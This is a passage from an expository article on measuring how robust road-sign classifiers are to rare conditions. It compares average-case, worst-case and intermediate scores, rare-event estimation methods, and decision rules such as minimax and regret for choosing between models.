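1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 36 billion frames a day

If the model fails on one frame in a billion, it fails on 36 frames a day across the fleet. If all the cars were on the road at once, the fleet would process as many frames in a tenth of a second as a million-frame test contains.

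Large fleets also encounter the full range of rare conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 such conditions, such as a sign half covered by snow or a low sun behind a wet windscreen, and each occurs in one frame in a million. Together they make up 0.1% of frames, or 36 million a day. A random test set of 10,000 frames would contain about ten of these frames and miss about 990 of the conditions. A model that failed in all 1,000 conditions would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy.

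### What the 36 frames leave out

The 36 failed frames are unlikely to be 36 separate incidents, because neighbouring frames are similar. Gu and colleagues found that the closer two frames were in time, the more likely a model was to get both right. If a typical failure lasts three seconds, it spans 30 frames, and the fleet has about one incident a day. For a car that stores the signs it detects, that incident is more dangerous than 30 scattered errors. Failures can also cluster across cars. The fleet could have the same average if it had no failures for a year and then 13,000 failed frames on one foggy morning.

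This dependence also weakens the evidence from sampling. A million frames of video at ten frames a second is only 28 hours of driving. If conditions stay much the same for a minute at a time, the tester has only about 1,700 separate tests. By the 3/p rule, a test with no failures rules out only failures that affect more than about one minute in 560. The dependence between frames is therefore a fair objection to the figure of 36, but it doesn't make a million-frame test sufficient.

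A bigger problem is that the figure assumes a failure rate nobody has measured. A search that finds a failure shows the conditions under which it occurs, but not how often. In this fleet, a failure that affects one frame in a thousand occurs 36 million times a day, while one that affects one frame in a trillion occurs about once every four weeks. An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know how often a failure occurs.

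After a search finds a failure, the tester can often estimate how frequently it would occur in practice. If the classifier misreads the stop sign at 12°, a few tests at nearby angles might show that it also fails at 11° but not at 10° or 13°. Measurements of real signs might then show that 1.2% of them lean at the angles where it fails, as in the earlier example, which would make the repair urgent. Estimation is harder with several parameters and requires estimators designed for rare events. Any estimate also depends on knowing how often the conditions occur.

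An unsuccessful search is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Carlini and colleagues call it strong evidence, but that holds only if a powerful adversary has really tried. They describe robustness as a "negative goal" because the tester has to show that no attack works, and they consider standard attacks with default settings of very limited use against a new defence. The same caution should apply to a search over weather conditions that someone tuned on a different model.

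Even a good search doesn't bound the failure rate. If 3,000 random tests produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tries under the chosen distribution. Running CMA-ES for 3,000 steps without finding a failure doesn't support such a claim, although the search may have been the harder test. As a compromise, the tester can split the budget between 1,500 random tests, which still rule out a rate above one in 500 with the same confidence if none fails, and 1,500 tries at searching for failures too rare for the random tests to find.

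## Scores between the average and the worst case

A tester who splits the budget between random tests and a search gets an estimate of how often the model fails and a list of conditions in which it fails. But people who approve or buy the model often want one number. Researchers have proposed several scores that lie between average accuracy and worst-case accuracy. The simplest reverses the order of averaging and finding the worst case.

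### One condition for every image

Suppose a tester photographs three signs in three conditions, and the model misreads each sign in a different one.

| | Fog | Rain | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Sign 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Sign 3 | right | right | wrong |

The model is right six times out of nine, so its average accuracy is 67%. Every sign has a condition in which the model misreads it, so worst-case accuracy is 0%. But fog affects all three signs at once, and the model reads two of them correctly. It also reads two correctly in rain and two in low sun, so accuracy in the worst shared condition is also 67%.

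As with model A, this score depends on how the failures are spread. If the model misread all three signs in fog and none in the other conditions, it would score 0%, and the average would stay the same.

The three scores always come in the same order:

E_x [ min_θ c(x, θ) ] ≤ min_θ E_x [ c(x, θ) ] ≤ E_x [ E_θ [ c(x, θ) ] ]

The first inequality holds because a model can't do worse on an image in a shared condition than in that image's own worst condition. The second holds because the lowest of several accuracies can't exceed their average. The middle score is the earlier "lowest accuracy in the domain". Computing it requires knowing the range of conditions but not how often each occurs. Weather boundary maps such as ALONSO's check a similar score at every setting.

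Many tests mix shared perturbations, such as fog, with separate ones, such as the tilt of each sign. If w is the weather and t is the tilt, the tester can take the worst weather and average over tilts:

min_w E_x [ E_t [ c(x, w, t) ] ]

A search over both for each image would give every sign on the road its own weather.

A per-image search that misses failures gives a score that is too high, but sampling error tends to make this score, the lowest of many measured accuracies, too low. Suppose a model reads 95% of signs correctly in each of 100 conditions, and the tester tries 200 new photographs in each. Some conditions will look worse by chance, and the lowest measured accuracy will be about 91%. The tester can correct this by testing the worst-looking condition again on new photographs and reporting the second result.

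### Softening the worst case for each image

Other scores are also calculated separately for each image but give less weight to very rare conditions. Most use the model's loss, not just whether its answer is right. For example, a model might classify one sign under 100 equally likely conditions. In 90 it is right, with a loss of 0.1. In nine it is narrowly wrong, with a loss of 1, and in the last it is confidently wrong, with a loss of 10. The mean loss is 0.28 and the largest is 10.

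Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the q-norm of the loss ℓ:

q-norm = ( E_θ [ ℓ(x, θ)^q ] )^(1/q)

The tester raises each loss to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the mean loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate the average and the score approaches the worst case.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, allow each image a small failing share. An image counts as right if its failing share, p(x), is no larger than a tolerance ρ:

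Probabilistic robustness = share of images with p(x) ≤ ρ

The sign in the example has a failing share of 10%, so it passes with a tolerance of 10% and fails with a tolerance of 5%. This score does not measure how wrong the model is, so the sign would get the same result if the model were narrowly wrong in all ten failing conditions.

The mean of the worst tail does depend on how wrong the model is. The tester picks a share τ of conditions, such as the worst 5%, and averages the loss over those alone. In the example the worst five conditions have losses of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 2.8. Financial analysts use the same quantity, called conditional value at risk, to describe bad outcomes for a portfolio. Robey and colleagues train with it because there is a formula for it that doesn't require sorting the conditions:

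Tail mean = min_a ( a + E_θ [ max(ℓ(x, θ) − a, 0) ] / τ )

For the sign, a = 1 gives the minimum. Only one condition's loss exceeds 1, and it does so by 9, so the formula gives 1 + (0.01 × 9) / 0.05 = 2.8, as before.

| Score | Result for the sign |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.28 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 1.05 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 6.3 |
| q-norm, q = 100 | 9.5 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 1.9 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 2.8 |
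| Mean of the worst 1% | 10 |
| Largest loss | 10 |
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 10% | pass |
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 5% | fail |

All these scores also work with plain right and wrong answers, if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. Models A and B from the first section then score as follows, with each average loss subtracted from 100%. (A fails on every image in 1% of conditions, and B fails on 1% of images in every condition.)

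| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | 80% | 99% |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 37% | 99% |
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 5% | 100% | 99% |
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 0.5% | 0% | 99% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 99% |

Model A scores slightly higher than B with one tolerance and much lower with another. A sharp cut-off can also give misleading scores away from the threshold. A third model that failed on every image in 4% of conditions would score 100% with a tolerance of 5%, despite making four times as many errors as A or B.

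### Who should set the parameters

The tolerance ρ is the easiest to connect to practical consequences. If 2,000 cars pass a sign each day and the road authority will accept one misreading a day, ρ is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Setting ρ means deciding how much harm is acceptable, so the decision belongs to whoever is accountable for that harm. It shouldn't be left to the engineers who train the model, because they have an interest in a high tolerance.

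The tail share τ is the smallest share of driving that deserves separate attention. An operator whose cars spend 5% of their time in snow or fog might set τ to 5%, though the worst 5% of conditions for a given sign are not necessarily the snowy and foggy ones.

The parameter q is harder to choose. Robey and colleagues object that it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. It can be read as a discount for rarity. When one very bad condition dominates the score, it contributes its loss multiplied by p^(1/q), where p is its probability. With q = 10, a condition that occurs once in a thousand frames counts for half its loss, and one that occurs once in a million counts for a quarter. A safety manager probably could not say whether half is the right weight. Rice and colleagues report results for several values of q, which seems the best way to use it.

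The worst-of-k score is also an intermediate score, although testers usually treat k as a search budget. If p is the chance of an error on an image in one random condition, the average of (1 − p)^k over images is the chance that a driver who meets an image in k independent conditions never sees an error. If a typical driver passes a sign ten times, k = 10 is a reasonable choice, and testers can measure how often drivers pass a sign. The formula doesn't apply to commuters, because their trips are not independent.

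### Experiments with rotations and with pixel noise

Rice and colleagues tested the q-norm on natural perturbations and pixel noise. For the natural perturbations, they rotated CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 10° either way, scaled them by up to 10%, cropped up to four pixels and sometimes flipped them. For the noise, they changed each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training and test | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst found |
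|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, geometric changes | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| Random geometric changes in training, geometric changes | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| Random noise in training, pixel noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial training, pixel noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

With pixel noise, which model looks better depends on q. The model trained on random noise has the lower loss at q = 10, and the adversarially trained one has the lower loss at q = 100. With geometric changes, the model trained on random changes is better at every q, so choosing between those two models doesn't require deciding whether the average or the worst case matters more.

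The geometric scores also approach the worst case much sooner. At q = 100 they are about 80% of the worst loss found, compared with 10% for the model trained on random noise. This suggests that bad rotations are much easier to find by chance than bad pixel patterns. The comparison is imperfect because the worst geometric loss was only the largest found by sampling, while the worst loss for noise came from a dedicated attack.

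Plain random draws underestimate the q-norm when q is large, since they seldom land on the conditions that dominate it. With 500 draws per image, they gave the ordinary model 3.69 at q = 100 instead of 4.64. Rice and colleagues avoid this with path sampling. It draws conditions with a probability proportional to P(θ) × ℓ(x, θ)^t and raises t gradually from 0 to q. The first draws come from the ordinary distribution, and later ones concentrate on high losses. The estimate is the geometric mean of all the losses along the way. It works because

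log(q-norm) = average over t from 0 to q of E_t [ log ℓ(x, θ) ]

where E_t is the average under the distribution for that t. To draw from these distributions, the method repeatedly makes a small random change, such as a turn of a few degrees. It always accepts a change that makes the condition more probable under the current distribution, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time.

Robey and colleagues tested only pixel noise, again up to 8 levels. These are their results on CIFAR-10 for ordinary training, adversarial training and training on the tail mean:

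| Training | Unaltered | Average under noise | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 1% | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tail mean | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Training on the tail mean gave the best score at both tolerances and barely reduced performance on unaltered images, but it gave no protection against an attacker. Ordinary training scored better than adversarial training at the 10% tolerance but worse at 1%.

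Robey and colleagues give a mathematical reason why robustness that tolerates a few failures reduces accuracy so little. In a simple two-class problem, they prove that for any tolerance above zero, the loss in accuracy from probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, while the loss from full worst-case robustness does not shrink. This is because a random change in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the one direction that would change the answer. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so 1/√d is about 2%.

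A rotation and a shift have three parameters, and for d = 3 the same ratio is 58%. The theorem concerns added noise and doesn't strictly apply to rotations, but the comparison suggests that tolerance may not be as easy to achieve for natural perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost about a third of its accuracy under a single random rotation and shift, and random pixel noise rarely reduces accuracy that much.

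Small tolerances are also hard to check. An image with a failing share of 2% should fail a tolerance of 1%. But 100 random draws have a 40% chance of producing at most one failure, and a tester would then pass the image.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a more recent training method that also uses only pixel noise. Standard adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each training image. The new method adds randomness to the search, so that it produces a spread of damaging images, and then gives the most extreme ones less weight. The table compares this method with standard adversarial training and one of its variants, MART, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

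| Training | Unaltered images | Strong random noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 49.6% | 59.0% | 24.0% |
| MART | 42.6% | 66.5% | 24.7% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 50.0% | 67.1% | 17.3% |

The new method resists random noise much better than standard adversarial training and about as well as MART. It is also more accurate than MART on unaltered images, but it is easier to attack. The figures for noise are higher than those for unaltered images, so they presumably cover only images that the model classified correctly before the noise was added.

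Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the weights because removing them lowered the figure for noise from 67.1% to 64.0%. But each image's weight is proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so an image with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of one with zero loss. Random variation between training runs seems a more likely cause of the three-point difference.

### Guarding against an unknown distribution

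Except for the worst shared condition, every score so far depends on P, the distribution of conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, say that justifying a particular distribution with evidence is often infeasible. They replace it with a set of permitted distributions and use the one that gives the lowest accuracy:

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness = E_x [ min_P E_θ~P [ c(x, θ) ] ], with P anywhere in the permitted set

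The lowest average accuracy over a set of distributions of conditions can't be higher than the average under any single distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than worst-case accuracy. If the set contains every possible distribution, it equals worst-case accuracy, because the most damaging distribution puts all its probability on the worst condition.

The stop sign from the opening example shows how much the score depends on the set of distributions the tester permits. The classifier misreads the sign when it is tilted 11°, 12° or 23° to the right. The tester could permit any normal distribution of tilts whose standard deviation is at least a stated minimum, whatever its mean.

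| Smallest permitted standard deviation | Lowest accuracy on this sign |
|---|---|
| 5° | 83% |
| 2° | 61% |
| 1° | 30% |
| No minimum | 0% |

The tester no longer has to know how signs lean, but does have to say how concentrated their tilts could be, which is sometimes easier. A manufacturer might not know the average error of a new camera bracket, but might know from older brackets that the errors vary by at least 2°.

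Wang and colleagues mention vibration and temperature drift as motives, but their experiments use pixel noise. They trained a small neural network to produce a mixture of normal distributions that was as damaging as possible while changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, 97.2% of the originally correct answers stayed correct under evenly distributed noise, 76.3% under noise from the learned distribution, 3.1% under a standard attack, and none under a stronger attack.

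The 76.3% is less cautious than it looks. In that test the noise could depend on both the image and its correct label. When Wang and colleagues let it depend on the label alone, they found a distribution that left only 64.9%. When it could depend on neither, they found one that left 73.3%, and when it could depend on the image alone, the best they found left 84.2%. Extra freedom can't raise the true minimum, since the network could always ignore the additional information. The search must therefore have missed the worst distribution, or learned one on the training images that worked less well on the test images. Either way, the reported score is too high. (Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores, which these figures contradict.)

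Other researchers have extended probabilistic robustness to colour shifts and geometric transformations. A set of distributions over three or four natural parameters should be easier to search than one over thousands of pixels, so searching for the worst distribution may suit weather and camera angles better than the noise used to test it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting finds rare failures and estimates how often they occur by treating each one as a series of fairly common steps. Physicists devised it around 1950 to study particles passing through a barrier.

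Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They use the margin, which is the model's score for the strongest wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The model fails when the margin reaches zero. The method works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 conditions from P and calculate the margin for each.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of the margins reach, and discard the other conditions.
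3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the margin below the level, and accept steps towards less common conditions only as often as P requires.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then count the share of conditions that fail.

If the tester keeps a tenth of the conditions in each of six rounds, and 30% of those in the seventh are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. The tester also gets thousands of failures, in roughly the proportions in which they would occur.

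Webb and colleagues tried splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. They used 500 requirements for which formal verification could establish whether a violation existed. Splitting found violations of all 172 requirements that the network could violate, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, where they tested only pixel noise, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

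The rarer the failure, the more model runs Webb and colleagues' method saves over plain sampling. At their usual setting of 1,000 steps per copy, each round after the first takes ten million runs. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion would take about 80 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 100 billion to measure it to within 10%. At the speed of Nugent and Deng's renderer, their method would take less than three days and plain sampling about nine years. For failures more common than about one in a million, plain sampling needs no more runs and is much simpler.

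Splitting has two limitations for natural perturbations. The tester must be able to change a condition slightly and see the result, which requires a simulator or a formula and rules out a fixed set of photographs. The margin must also start to shrink before conditions reach a failure. If the stop-sign classifier's margin is as large at 10° and 13° as it is upright, nothing steers the survivors toward 12°, and the method can miss the failure there. Webb and colleagues stop the search and report zero when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a zero can mean either that the model has no failures or that the search missed them.

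*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. A network passes at a given input if its estimated probability of failure around that input is below a critical level. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) also uses the network's gradients to estimate this probability more efficiently.

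### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the aircraft engineers' method for near mid-air collisions, takes a more direct route. Let Q be the distribution that the tester samples from, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in P. If f(θ) is 1 when the model fails and 0 when it doesn't, then

Failure probability = E_θ~P [ f(θ) ] = E_θ~Q [ f(θ) × P(θ) / Q(θ) ]

Weighting by P(θ)/Q(θ) gives the correct value on average, provided Q assigns some probability to every condition in which the model can fail.

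Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), whom *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) cites, used importance sampling to speed up safety tests of automated vehicles in lane changes. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose that in one lane change out of 100,000, another car cuts in dangerously close. A tester simulates 1,000 lane changes and makes half of them dangerous. Each dangerous one then has a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 1/50,000. If the automated car crashes in 100 of them and in none of the ordinary ones, the estimated crash rate is

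100 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 2 per million lane changes

Without steering, the tester would have to simulate 500,000 lane changes to see one crash on average.

The method can fail badly if the tester makes the wrong danger more common in the simulation. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary lane change out of 10,000, perhaps because of glare that nobody thought to make more common. The true rate is then about 102 per million, but the 500 ordinary lane changes in the simulation have only a 5% chance of including such a crash. In the other 95% of tests, the tester will report an estimate of about 2 per million that looks precise. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare test that includes a glare crash gives about 2,000 per million, but a tester usually runs the test only once.

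This tester effectively drew half the conditions from P, which at least keeps any weight from exceeding 2. To choose the other half, a tester can first run a worst-case search and centre part of Q on each kind of failure it finds, then sample from the mixture to estimate how often those failures occur.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose another way to choose Q. They first use a mathematical approximation of the network to mark every region of inputs that might contain a failure. The marked regions contain every failure, but also inputs that don't cause one, so the method then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of the marked area fails.

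Webb and colleagues prefer splitting because importance sampling works poorly with many parameters. The weights multiply across parameters, so if Q differs from P by a factor of 1.5 in each of the 69 parameters of Nugent and Deng's rooms, the weights can be off by a factor of more than a trillion, and a handful of draws will determine the estimate. This is much less of a problem with only three parameters, such as fog density, sun angle and camera tilt.

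### Do these methods settle the dispute?

The people who developed these methods tend to present them as an alternative to choosing between the average and the worst case. Rice and colleagues think people very likely want robustness somewhere between the two. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications have an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level. They make an exception for an effective adversary, who may exploit a failure that would almost never occur by chance. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) also starts from perturbations that arise by chance.

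But each method needs at least one input that somebody has to justify:

| Method | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| Worst shared condition | A range of conditions |
| q-norm | A distribution and q |
| Probabilistic robustness | A distribution and a tolerance |
| Tail mean | A distribution and a tail share |
| Non-parametric probabilistic robustness | A set of permitted distributions |
| Splitting and importance sampling | A distribution |

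Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that probabilistic robustness adds a tolerance parameter, which needs its own justification and makes the score harder to interpret. Testers also can't verify the score exactly from a finite sample, so they need another parameter for how confident they want to be. The result involves three nested probabilities, which few buyers will understand.

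The distribution is the bigger difficulty, because faster simulation doesn't improve it. In the lane-change example, suppose the figure of one dangerous cut-in per 100,000 came from three such events in 300,000 recorded lane changes. With so few events, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of that figure to about three times it. The crash rate from dangerous cut-ins could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per million, however many lane changes the tester simulates. This is the worst-case camp's original complaint, and it applies most strongly to the rare conditions these methods are supposed to measure.

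These scores make the disagreement smaller and more specific. Two engineers who disagree about how often cars cut in can use the same simulations and change only the weights. If the car being tested meets the target under both estimates, they don't need to settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, they know which frequency to measure.

A tolerance can't be measured in this way, and it can hide who bears the risk. With a tolerance of 1%, model A scores 100% whether its failures are spread equally across all drivers or all occur in the one car in a hundred with a bad camera tilt. Accuracy in the worst shared condition would distinguish these two cases.

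## Choosing between models when the scores disagree

A car's sign reader runs one model, so its developer has to pick one even when average accuracy and worst-case accuracy rank the candidates differently. Even if nobody ever attacks the car, the choice of score can determine whether drivers get a model that misreads a few more upright signs or one that misreads most tilted signs.

Engstrom and colleagues trained classifiers that pose this choice. In "worst-of-10" training, they tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as standard training. Another classifier, which they trained against small pixel changes, never saw deliberately rotated images. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

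| Training | Unperturbed images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| Pixel-adversarial | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |

The standard classifier is the best of the four on unperturbed images and the worst in the grid search.

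### Goodfellow's 7.1%

Ian Goodfellow's dissent in the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues offers a way to choose. He argues that developers should approximate the conditions a model will meet in use, including whether an attacker is present. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

His example is a plot from an earlier paper he wrote with Kannan and Kurakin. It compares an undefended model with two defended ones, ALP and M-PGD. ALP is less accurate than the undefended model on ordinary images but more accurate under attack. To justify using ALP, a developer would have to expect attackers to be present at least 7.1% of the time and to use the same attack as the test.

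M-PGD is never the best choice, although it beats ALP on ordinary images and beats the undefended model under attack. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Model | No attacker | Attacker always present | Attacker present one time in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 76.7% |
| Y | 80% | 60% | 76.7% |
| Z | 83% | 30% | 74.2% |

X is best when attackers are rarer than one in six, and Y is best when they are more common. Z comes second on both of the original scores, but it is a poor compromise because either X or Y beats it at every share of attackers.

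The 7.1% threshold also depends on the attack, which took only ten steps. The threshold is low because ALP gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost on ordinary images. If a stronger attack halved that gain, the threshold would rise to about 13%.

Goodfellow's reasoning doesn't apply directly to weather. He notes that an attacker can exploit errors that occupy zero volume among all possible images by knowing where to find them. Fog occurs regardless of where a model's errors are. A developer can still give the worst case some weight, but that weight can't represent the share of attackers.

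### The break-even weight

Let λ be the weight on the worst case. A model's combined score is then

(1 − λ) × ordinary accuracy + λ × worst-case accuracy

Suppose that replacing one model with a more robust one loses L points of ordinary accuracy and gains G points of worst-case accuracy. The replacement has the higher combined score if λG > (1 − λ)L, which means

λ > L / (L + G)

Compared with standard training, worst-of-10 training lowers accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 1.28 points (from 92.62% to 91.34%) and raises accuracy in the grid search by 66.37 points (from 2.80% to 69.17%). In a weighted average of the two accuracies, worst-of-10 training scores higher if the grid search gets more than 1.9% of the weight (1.28 / (1.28 + 66.37)), so a developer who cares even slightly about the worst case should choose it.

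The answer can change completely if ordinary images are themselves rotated and shifted. The table gives the break-even weight for each alternative to standard training, including two on ImageNet:

| Alternative to standard training | Ordinary images unperturbed | Ordinary images randomly rotated and shifted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 1.9% | better on both scores |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 4.4% | better on both scores |
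| CIFAR-10, pixel-adversarial | 79.4% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | better on both scores | better on both scores |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 87.1% | better on both scores |

In the last row, the developer needs to give the worst case a weight of either 87% or zero, depending on what ordinary images look like. Finding out what those images look like is more useful than debating how much the worst case should count.

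Most real cameras produce a mix of upright and perturbed images. If some CIFAR-10 images were randomly rotated and shifted and the rest were upright, worst-of-10 training would lose 1.28 points of accuracy on the upright images and gain 31.42 on the others. It would have the higher average accuracy if more than 3.9% of the images were perturbed. A developer who knows that one image in 20 is perturbed this way can therefore choose worst-of-10 training on average accuracy alone.

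The case for the pixel-adversarial classifier is much weaker. Its break-even weight of 44.7% comes from losing 2.60 points on randomly perturbed images and gaining 3.22 in the grid search. If each accuracy comes from a separate sample of 10,000 images, chance could move the 2.60 by about 1.35 points either way, which puts the break-even weight anywhere from 28% to 55%. The gain also disappears in a weaker search that takes the worst of ten random tries, where the pixel-adversarial classifier scores 19.38% and the standard one 20.13%. A tester who ran only that search would find the pixel-adversarial classifier worse on every score, so no weight could justify choosing it.

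These weights treat all errors as equally harmful. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of spam filters don't do this, because losing an important email does more harm than letting spam through. If an error in the worst case does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even weight becomes L / (L + kG). With k = 10, the break-even weight for worst-of-10 training falls from 1.9% to 0.2%.

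### Nature as an opponent

Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about whether to prepare for the worst when nobody knows how likely it is. In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald described a statistician who must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald thought it reasonable for a statistician who uses no prior probabilities to follow the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose greatest expected loss is smallest.

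Wald later noticed that the problem resembles a two-player game in which Nature picks the state and the statistician picks the action. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) applied theorems about such games to prove that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. People often explain the rule as if Nature had intentions, though the mathematics doesn't require this. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, for example, describes the decision maker as playing safe by treating Nature as an adversary.

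The obvious objection is that Nature isn't an opponent. Savage makes a more precise objection in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), where he distinguishes two versions of the minimax rule and calls one of them "utterly untenable for statistics".

His example is a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury counted as a loss of 10 if it isn't. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible loss will buy a new ladder.

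Now suppose a free test is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, which is more than 1. The rule still requires a new ladder, even after the old one passes. No imperfect test can change the decision, which Savage regards as absurd.

Choosing a model by worst-case accuracy alone also disregards how often each perturbation occurs. A developer could measure 10,000 road signs, find them all within 2° of upright, and still have to choose the model that does best at 30° under this rule. The measurements would affect the choice only if the developer used them to narrow the range of tilts tested, but no finite number of measurements can show that a 30° tilt is impossible.

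### Minimising regret

Savage's preferred version of the rule compares each action with the best one available in the same state. He calls the shortfall "loss", but most people now call it regret. If the old ladder is sound, buying a new one has a regret of 2, because it costs 1 when using the old one would have gained 1. Relying on the 99% test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the old ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound. Someone who minimises the greatest regret would therefore rely on the test rather than always buy a new ladder.

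Savage says people who call the minimax rule "ultrapessimistic", or think it assumes a malevolent Nature, have confused regret with plain loss. His defence doesn't cover worst-case accuracy, which measures how badly a model does rather than how much better another model would have done.

Maximising worst-case accuracy and minimising the greatest regret can favour different classifiers. Suppose a developer must choose between standard and pixel-adversarial training, and the images will either all be upright or all be at their worst grid point. Worst-case accuracy favours the pixel-adversarial classifier, by 6.02% to 2.80%. But its regret, the accuracy lost by not choosing the other classifier, is 12.41 points if the images are upright, while the standard classifier's is 3.22 points if they are at their worst grid point. Minimising the greatest regret therefore favours the standard classifier,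 which seems the better choice. Between standard and worst-of-10 training, both criteria favour worst-of-10, whose greatest regret is 1.28 points, compared with 66.37 for standard training.

Savage accepts the regret rule only when the greatest regret is small compared with what other actions risk, and when those risks arise in states that aren't "nearly incredible". Without an attacker, it is nearly incredible that every image will arrive at its own worst angle. But random tilts are credible, and they alone would give the standard classifier a regret of 31 points.

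Minimising regret can still mean ignoring what people know. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Someone minimising regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have bet against it.

Another of Savage's examples, which he credits to Herman Rubin, applies directly to measuring a model's accuracy. The usual estimate is the share of tests that the model passes. The minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards 50%. With 100,000 tests, this reduces the expected squared error by at most 0.64%, and only if the true accuracy is within about four points of 50%. If the true accuracy is 95%, its expected squared error is about five times that of the usual estimate. Savage calculates that a person should prefer the usual estimate unless he is at least 84% sure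 that the true share lies between 40% and 60%. This is also a break-even weight, and few people testing working models would be that sure.

Regret also has a problem with shortlists, which Savage attributes to Herman Chernoff. Adding a model that nobody chooses can reverse the order of the others. In this invented example, the accuracies are for conditions that all images share:

| Model | Clear | Fog | Greatest regret, first two models | Greatest regret, all three |
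|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 80% | 75% | 10 | 17 |
| Third | 97% | 40% | not on the list | 35 |

The developer picks the second model from a shortlist of two, but switches to the first when the third is added. Savage compares this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and buys a duck instead. He replies that the rule is only a rule of thumb and that nobody claims it finds the best action. A combined score with a fixed λ avoids the problem, because a model's score doesn't depend on the other models.

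Savage also adapts the rule to groups whose members agree about what they value but not about probabilities. The group picks the action that minimises the greatest regret any member expects. Suppose one engineer thinks all images will be upright and another thinks 10% will be randomly rotated and shifted. The first expects a regret of 1.28 points from worst-of-10 training, and the second expects 1.99 from standard training, so the group chooses worst-of-10. If the second engineer instead thought 5% would be rotated and shifted, the expected regret from standard training would be only 0.36 points and the group would choose standard training.

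Savage's criticisms of this rule apply well to safety committees. Under the rule, an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or twenty do, and members can gain by lying. For example, an engineer whose estimate is 5% but who prefers worst-of-10 training has a reason to report 10%.

### If part of the distribution is unknown

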